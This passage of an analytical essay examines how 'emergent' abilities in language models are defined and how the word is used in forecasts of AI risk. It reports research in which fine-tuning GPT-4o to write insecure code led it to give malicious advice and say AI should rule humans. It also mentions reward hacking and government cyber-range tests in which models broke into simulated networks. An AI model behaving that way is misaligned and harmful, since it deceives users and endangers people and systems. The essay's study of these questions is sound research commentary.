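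A commenter on the LessWrong summary made much the same objection a year before the announcement. The commenter argued that if abilities come from in-context learning, clever prompting may get far more out of existing models than anyone has seen, which is a reason for more concern. The co-author replied that the paper addressed a narrower fear, that models have hidden abilities to plan and reason independently of what their prompts require. The experiments are relevant to that fear, but such abilities are only one way an AI system could be dangerous, and the university announced a conclusion about all the ways.

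The university also forecast that larger models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills." Developers have since trained models specifically to reason, with great success, so the forecast would have offered little reassurance even if it had been correct about the effect of size alone.

The researchers themselves were more careful. Iryna Gurevych, who led the study, said in the same announcement that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all," only that evidence does not support the emergence of the complex thinking behind certain threats. Her own university chose the title *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024) and left out the conclusion about existential risk. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Bonial and colleagues limit their claims to text-only models and exclude agents and models that use tools. This exclusion is large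 because, after a single human instruction, an agent can take many steps, with its earlier output included in each new prompt.

GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?* left out the qualifications and said the study had found that artificial intelligence "doesn't actually pose an existential risk to humans."

### What would show that an ability is untrained

Rogers and Luccioni argue that nobody can establish the strong claim, that the training data held nothing like the ability, without examining the data. Outsiders cannot do this for commercial models whose data is secret. A new test does not solve the problem, because researchers have no good method for finding training text that resembles a question without matching it word for word. Near-duplicates occur even in benchmarks with their own, much smaller training sets. Rogers and Luccioni cite a finding that about 30%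 of the test questions in three popular question-answering benchmarks had a near-duplicate in the training set.

An answer would have to do two things: search the data for anything relevant, then train the model again without it. Briakou and colleagues did both on a small scale. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on a sample of PaLM's data, then trained them again after replacing the text that contained translation pairs, about 0.5% of the total. They measured translation into English with BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation. For French, German, Spanish and Italian, with zero-shot prompts, the results were:

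| Model | All data | Without translation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | 24.0 | 22.2 |

The small model lost much of its ability without that half a percent, while the larger one lost little. With nearly all the non-English text removed, the larger model still scored 17.3. But the filters had missed some foreign text, and the ability was limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet, where shared words and spellings can help a model. The score is therefore not clear evidence of an ability without training data. Nobody has repeated the experiment at PaLM's full size of 540 billion parameters.

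An easier approach is to invent something that cannot be in the training data. Bonial and colleagues report that models given one definition of a made-up idiom, "winking at pringles" (to indulge in frivolity), could interpret new sentences that used it. The training text certainly didn't contain the idiom, but it did contain enormous numbers of definitions followed by uses of the defined word. So "nothing like it" is unclear without a standard for how similar is too similar, and it makes more sense to ask how much a task can differ from the training data before a model fails.

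### Emergence as a simpler description of the inside

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell propose to call an ability emergent only if it comes with a new *coarse-grained* representation inside the network, which means a simpler summary that replaces many details and still predicts what the system will do. In fluid dynamics, for example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density, without tracking individual molecules. Under this definition, an emergent ability doesn't have to appear suddenly, and what developers intended doesn't matter.

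Their test case is OthelloGPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside the network, although nobody had given it one. Krakauer and colleagues call this a possible but unproven example. They think there is only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose moves. A later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", which would not be much of a simplification.

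The proposal has the advantage of restoring Anderson's comparison between a whole and its parts. It also lets researchers test whether an ability is "new in kind" by looking inside a network, and changing the metric cannot change the answer. Baherwani and colleagues' experiment with copied attention patterns provides the kind of causal evidence the proposal needs, but they would also have to show that the patterns amount to a simpler description.

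This definition also excludes a model that passes every test with a huge collection of separate tricks, however suddenly its abilities appear. A program that starts to work when someone adds its last missing line would not count either, despite the jump in performance. Almost none of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list would count as emergent until someone found the right structure inside the models, and outsiders cannot look inside most commercial ones. Krakauer and colleagues also would not call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. OthelloGPT qualifies only because it was trained to predict legal moves rather than to represent the board.

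Havlík also starts from complex systems but uses a much looser standard, under which deep networks have emergent abilities because these belong to the whole network and to no single neuron. Large language models meet this standard, but so does a simple network that sorts reviews into positive and negative, as Rogers and Luccioni say of a similar definition. The standard therefore cannot distinguish large models from simpler ones.

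### "Emergent misalignment"

More recent research still uses "emergent" to mean "untrained." In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The resulting model also gave malicious advice and said that AI should rule over humans, in conversations unrelated to code. "Misalignment" here means behavior that goes against what the developers or users want. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti and colleagues cite another paper, titled *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Reward hacking is when a model earns high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

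In Betley and colleagues' experiment, "emergent" means that the fine-tuning did not aim at the broad change in behavior. They compared a model before and after fine-tuning, not a small model with a large one, so the result does not depend on a jump in a scaling curve. The "mirage" paper's argument that emergent abilities are an effect of scoring is therefore no reason to doubt emergent misalignment. This sense of "emergent" also does not require that the training data contained nothing similar. The fine-tuning examples contained only code, but pre-training text contains many villains and stories about machines that turn on people.

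## What the word does in forecasts of AI risk

Some writers on AI risk argue that language models have emergent abilities, so a dangerous ability may appear without warning. Others reply that emergent abilities are a mirage, so there is less to fear. In both arguments, "emergent" means one thing in the evidence and another in the conclusion.

### The warning

CSET illustrates the warning with hacking. If models suddenly became able to find and exploit critical software flaws at a certain scale, that would be harder to handle than a more predictable improvement. Spelled out, the argument often goes like this:

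1. Language models have emergent abilities.
2. Emergent abilities cannot be predicted from smaller models.
3. Some of the abilities that future models gain will be dangerous.
4. So dangerous abilities may arrive without notice.

Step 1 is best supported when "emergent" means "larger-only", because researchers have found many tasks that big models can do and small ones cannot. Step 2 requires the word to mean "unpredictable", which does not follow from "larger-only". Someone who defends step 1 with Wei and colleagues' list of abilities still needs separate evidence for step 2.

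CSET avoids this slip by defining emergent abilities from the start as ones that appear suddenly and unpredictably. This definition repairs the logic but makes step 1 harder to prove, because showing that small models lack an ability is no longer enough. CSET also points out that every ability of a neural network is emergent in the older, complex-systems sense, because developers design only the network's structure and its training algorithm. A reader who confused the two senses would conclude that every ability is unpredictable, even though developers can safely expect their next model to write grammatical English.

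Another gap comes before step 4. Step 2 is about what people know before anyone tests the larger model, while "without notice" suggests that they still don't know when the harm begins. In between, the developer can test the finished model before releasing it. CSET gives reasons why such testing may fail. Someone may later discover a simple prompting technique that makes the model much better at a task, and a test can show that a model has an ability but generally not that it lacks one. These are good reasons to worry, but they apply equally to abilities that improved gradually.

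### The reassurance

The opposite argument also takes four steps:

1. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that emergent abilities are a mirage.
2. So language models do not have emergent abilities.
3. A dangerous ability that arrived without notice would be an emergent ability.
4. So no dangerous ability will arrive without notice.

In step 1 "emergent" means sudden, and even there the step overstates a paper that found only that many reported jumps disappear under other metrics. In step 3 it means unforeseen. An ability can improve steadily for years without anyone measuring it, so the conclusion does not follow. (The University of Bath's 2024 announcement reached a similar conclusion by a different route, from experiments on prompting.)

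### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, six members of the US House science committee, three from each party, wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI Safety Institute. They urged care in funding AI safety research, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They wrote that an analysis that found "emergent capabilities" had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis."

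The letter cites *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 study of GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, as the analysis, though CSET took the letter to mean Wei and colleagues' paper. It cites the "mirage" paper as the refutation.

Bubeck and colleagues gave an early version of GPT-4 a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and law, and argued that it came close to human performance on many of them. When they mention "the emergence of human-level abilities" in the latest models, they use "emergence" in its everyday sense of something appearing. Their main claim is about how good one model is, and its truth doesn't depend on whether performance improved smoothly from smaller models to GPT-4.

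Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo studied how sharply language models' performance improves with scale, and they did not test GPT-4, so their findings cannot show that it fails at law or coding. Similarly, measuring a girl only once a year can make steady growth look like a spurt, but discovering this does not change her height.

There are other reasons to doubt *Sparks*. It relied heavily on individual examples, and outsiders could not check whether GPT-4's training data contained the answers. A critic who raised these points would be disputing what Bubeck and colleagues claimed.

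Even if the members had cited Wei and colleagues, "debunked" would have been too strong, because larger models can still do sums that smaller ones almost always get wrong. But their letter was about the quality of research, and they were not arguing that there would be warning signs before dangerous abilities appeared. A reader who already believed that could easily have taken the letter as support.

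### The warning without the word

The warning survives if "emergent" is removed from it:

1. At some level of skill, a model makes a serious harm much easier to cause.
2. Preparing for that, for example by repairing vulnerable software, takes time.
3. Evaluators may not foresee early enough when a model will reach that level.
4. So a model may reach it before the preparations are finished.

Defenders can get too little warning even when a dangerous ability improves steadily, without a jump. Suppose that the best model's success rate at breaking into test networks rises by five percentage points every month, that 50% is the dangerous level, and that defenders need six months to prepare. Evaluators run their first test in January and get 30%. They test again in July and get 60%, so the model reached the dangerous level in May. They couldn't have predicted this in January, because a single result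 doesn't show a trend. If they had also tested the previous December and got 25%, they could have predicted the May date in January, but the defenders would still have been two months short.

Nor is a jump sufficient. If someone forecasts it early enough, the defenders can be ready.

The model doesn't have to be larger, either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview, had completed it before.

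A smooth curve on some metric is not enough for reassurance, because researchers may devise the metric only after the ability has appeared. CSET notes that researchers devised the alternative metrics in the "mirage" paper only after others had found the jumps. Correct digits in a sum are also unusually easy to count. CSET contrasts them with a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. The models of the time did not seem to help. It took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run such trials. Finding an easily measured score that predicts the scale at which a model would start to help would not be straightforward.

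### Unpredictable by whom, from what and how far ahead

Even the restated warning depends on what evaluators can foresee. The word "unpredictable" is too vague to describe this unless the writer also specifies who is predicting, from what data, and how far ahead.

"Predict" is also ambiguous. CSET writes that partial-credit scores allowed the "mirage" researchers to "directly predict" the sudden changes in accuracy. Here the word means calculating one score from another after the test, not forecasting.

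A developer may be able to predict an ability that an outsider, such as a government, can't. The link that Du and colleagues found between prediction error and test scores also holds across different model designs, as long as the training data is the same, according to work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues described in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). A developer can keep the data fixed across a series of small trial models and use them to forecast a big one. An outsider who compares models from two companies usually can't keep the data fixed.

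The accuracy of forecasts can also differ from year to year. Jacob Steinhardt, whose blog post was the source of Wei and colleagues' general definition of emergence, has run forecasting contests with real money at stake. According to CSET, the forecasts made in 2021 dramatically underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks in 2022. Those made in 2022 for 2023 were much more accurate. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the forecasters had learned something or had been lucky.

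### Attempts to predict scores on particular tasks

A multiple-choice score is hard to forecast because whether a model picks the correct option depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

For example, suppose a small model spreads most of its probability over words that are not options, but gives the correct option 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 10% and a wrong one 12%. It gets the question wrong even though the probability of the correct answer is five times higher. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest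 that scaling laws for wrong options might be possible.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often scores on particular tasks follow a simple curve at all. The usual method has two stages. A forecaster first uses a scaling law to estimate *x*, the larger model's prediction error on text held back from training. The forecaster then converts this into a test score with a formula such as

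score = *a* × exp(*c* × *x*) + *b*,

where *a*, *b* and *c* come from fitting the formula to smaller models.

Lourie and colleagues reexamined another group's published results for 46 tasks. Only 18 of them, or 39%, followed this kind of curve closely. They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups: scores that fell as models improved at predicting text, scores that rose and fell, scores too noisy to extrapolate, scores with no trend, and "breakthroughs", in which scores followed an S-shaped curve. Only the breakthroughs resemble the sudden rises that people call emergent, but the other four groups are also hard to forecast.

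Lourie and colleagues classified the curves after all the results were in, so the 39% is not a success rate for forecasts. The figure also depends on how researchers run the tests. On the CommonsenseQA benchmark, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, which used different models, different prompts and a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models were too similar in prediction error.

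The AI Security Institute has a measure of hacking skill that doesn't depend on a single test. Its staff estimate how long each of a set of hacking tasks would take a human expert, then work out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. They call this the model's *time horizon*. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months

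new horizon = old horizon × 2^(*t*/*d*).

The AI Security Institute estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026. A year of growth from 16 minutes gives about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. The new estimate changed little when any one model was left out, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

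The institute says that its curve is not a prediction, but anyone who had extended it to make one would have guessed too low, even though the measure was designed for following trends. The set of tasks also included only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Once a model can do the hardest tasks in a set, the results no longer show how much harder a task it could do, and the next forecast would need that as its starting point.

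### GPT-6 Astra and the Zero Energy range

The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the institute published on 1 December 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

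The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than intended, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. These conditions limit what can be concluded from the result about attacks on real companies, but they matter less for the comparison between models.

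The result surprised the people who had built the test. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post by Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." His remark is good evidence that well-informed evaluators, who had already raised their forecasts repeatedly that year, still expected slower progress. Nobody can score it as a forecast, though, because he wrote it after the test and gave no date or probability.

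This comparison does not show that the ability is emergent, even though GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and its successors always succeeded. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line of models, and the newer models may differ from GPT-5.6 Sol in training data and methods as well as in size. The comparison therefore cannot show that scale made the difference, or that the ability would rise abruptly in a series of models that differed only in scale.

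A count of solved runs cannot show that progress was sudden, either, because it leaves out partial progress. For an earlier range, The Last Ones, the institute reported how many of 32 steps each model completed on average. Zero Energy has no planted route, so there is no ready-made list of steps to count.

Other tests suggest that Sol was some way along. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave both models challenges involving real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rates were:

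| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These are big improvements, but not a change from never succeeding to always succeeding. The difficulty labels are rough, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. The figures do not show how close Sol came to solving Zero Energy, but they do show that a model with no successes on one hacking test can have a fair number on another.

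Time limits can also create an apparent jump. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4, according to Constantin. If the institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, most of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have counted as failures, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would still have counted as successes. The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

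Tests of the finished models did give some warning. Before the institute published its report, OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the highest level on its scale. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's tests the model had found two previously unknown software flaws on its own and had taken full control of a hardened operating system. One criterion for the rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal, which is close to what Zero Energy tests. Anyone who knew of the rating had reason to expect that a model might beat the range. But this warning was available only after OpenAI had built the model.

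Thesis9 reports that the institute plans to split the next version of the range into two tests. In one, the model will start outside the network, and in the other it will already have a foothold inside. If a model can do only one of these, the results will show it, so forecasters will have some evidence before a model can do both.
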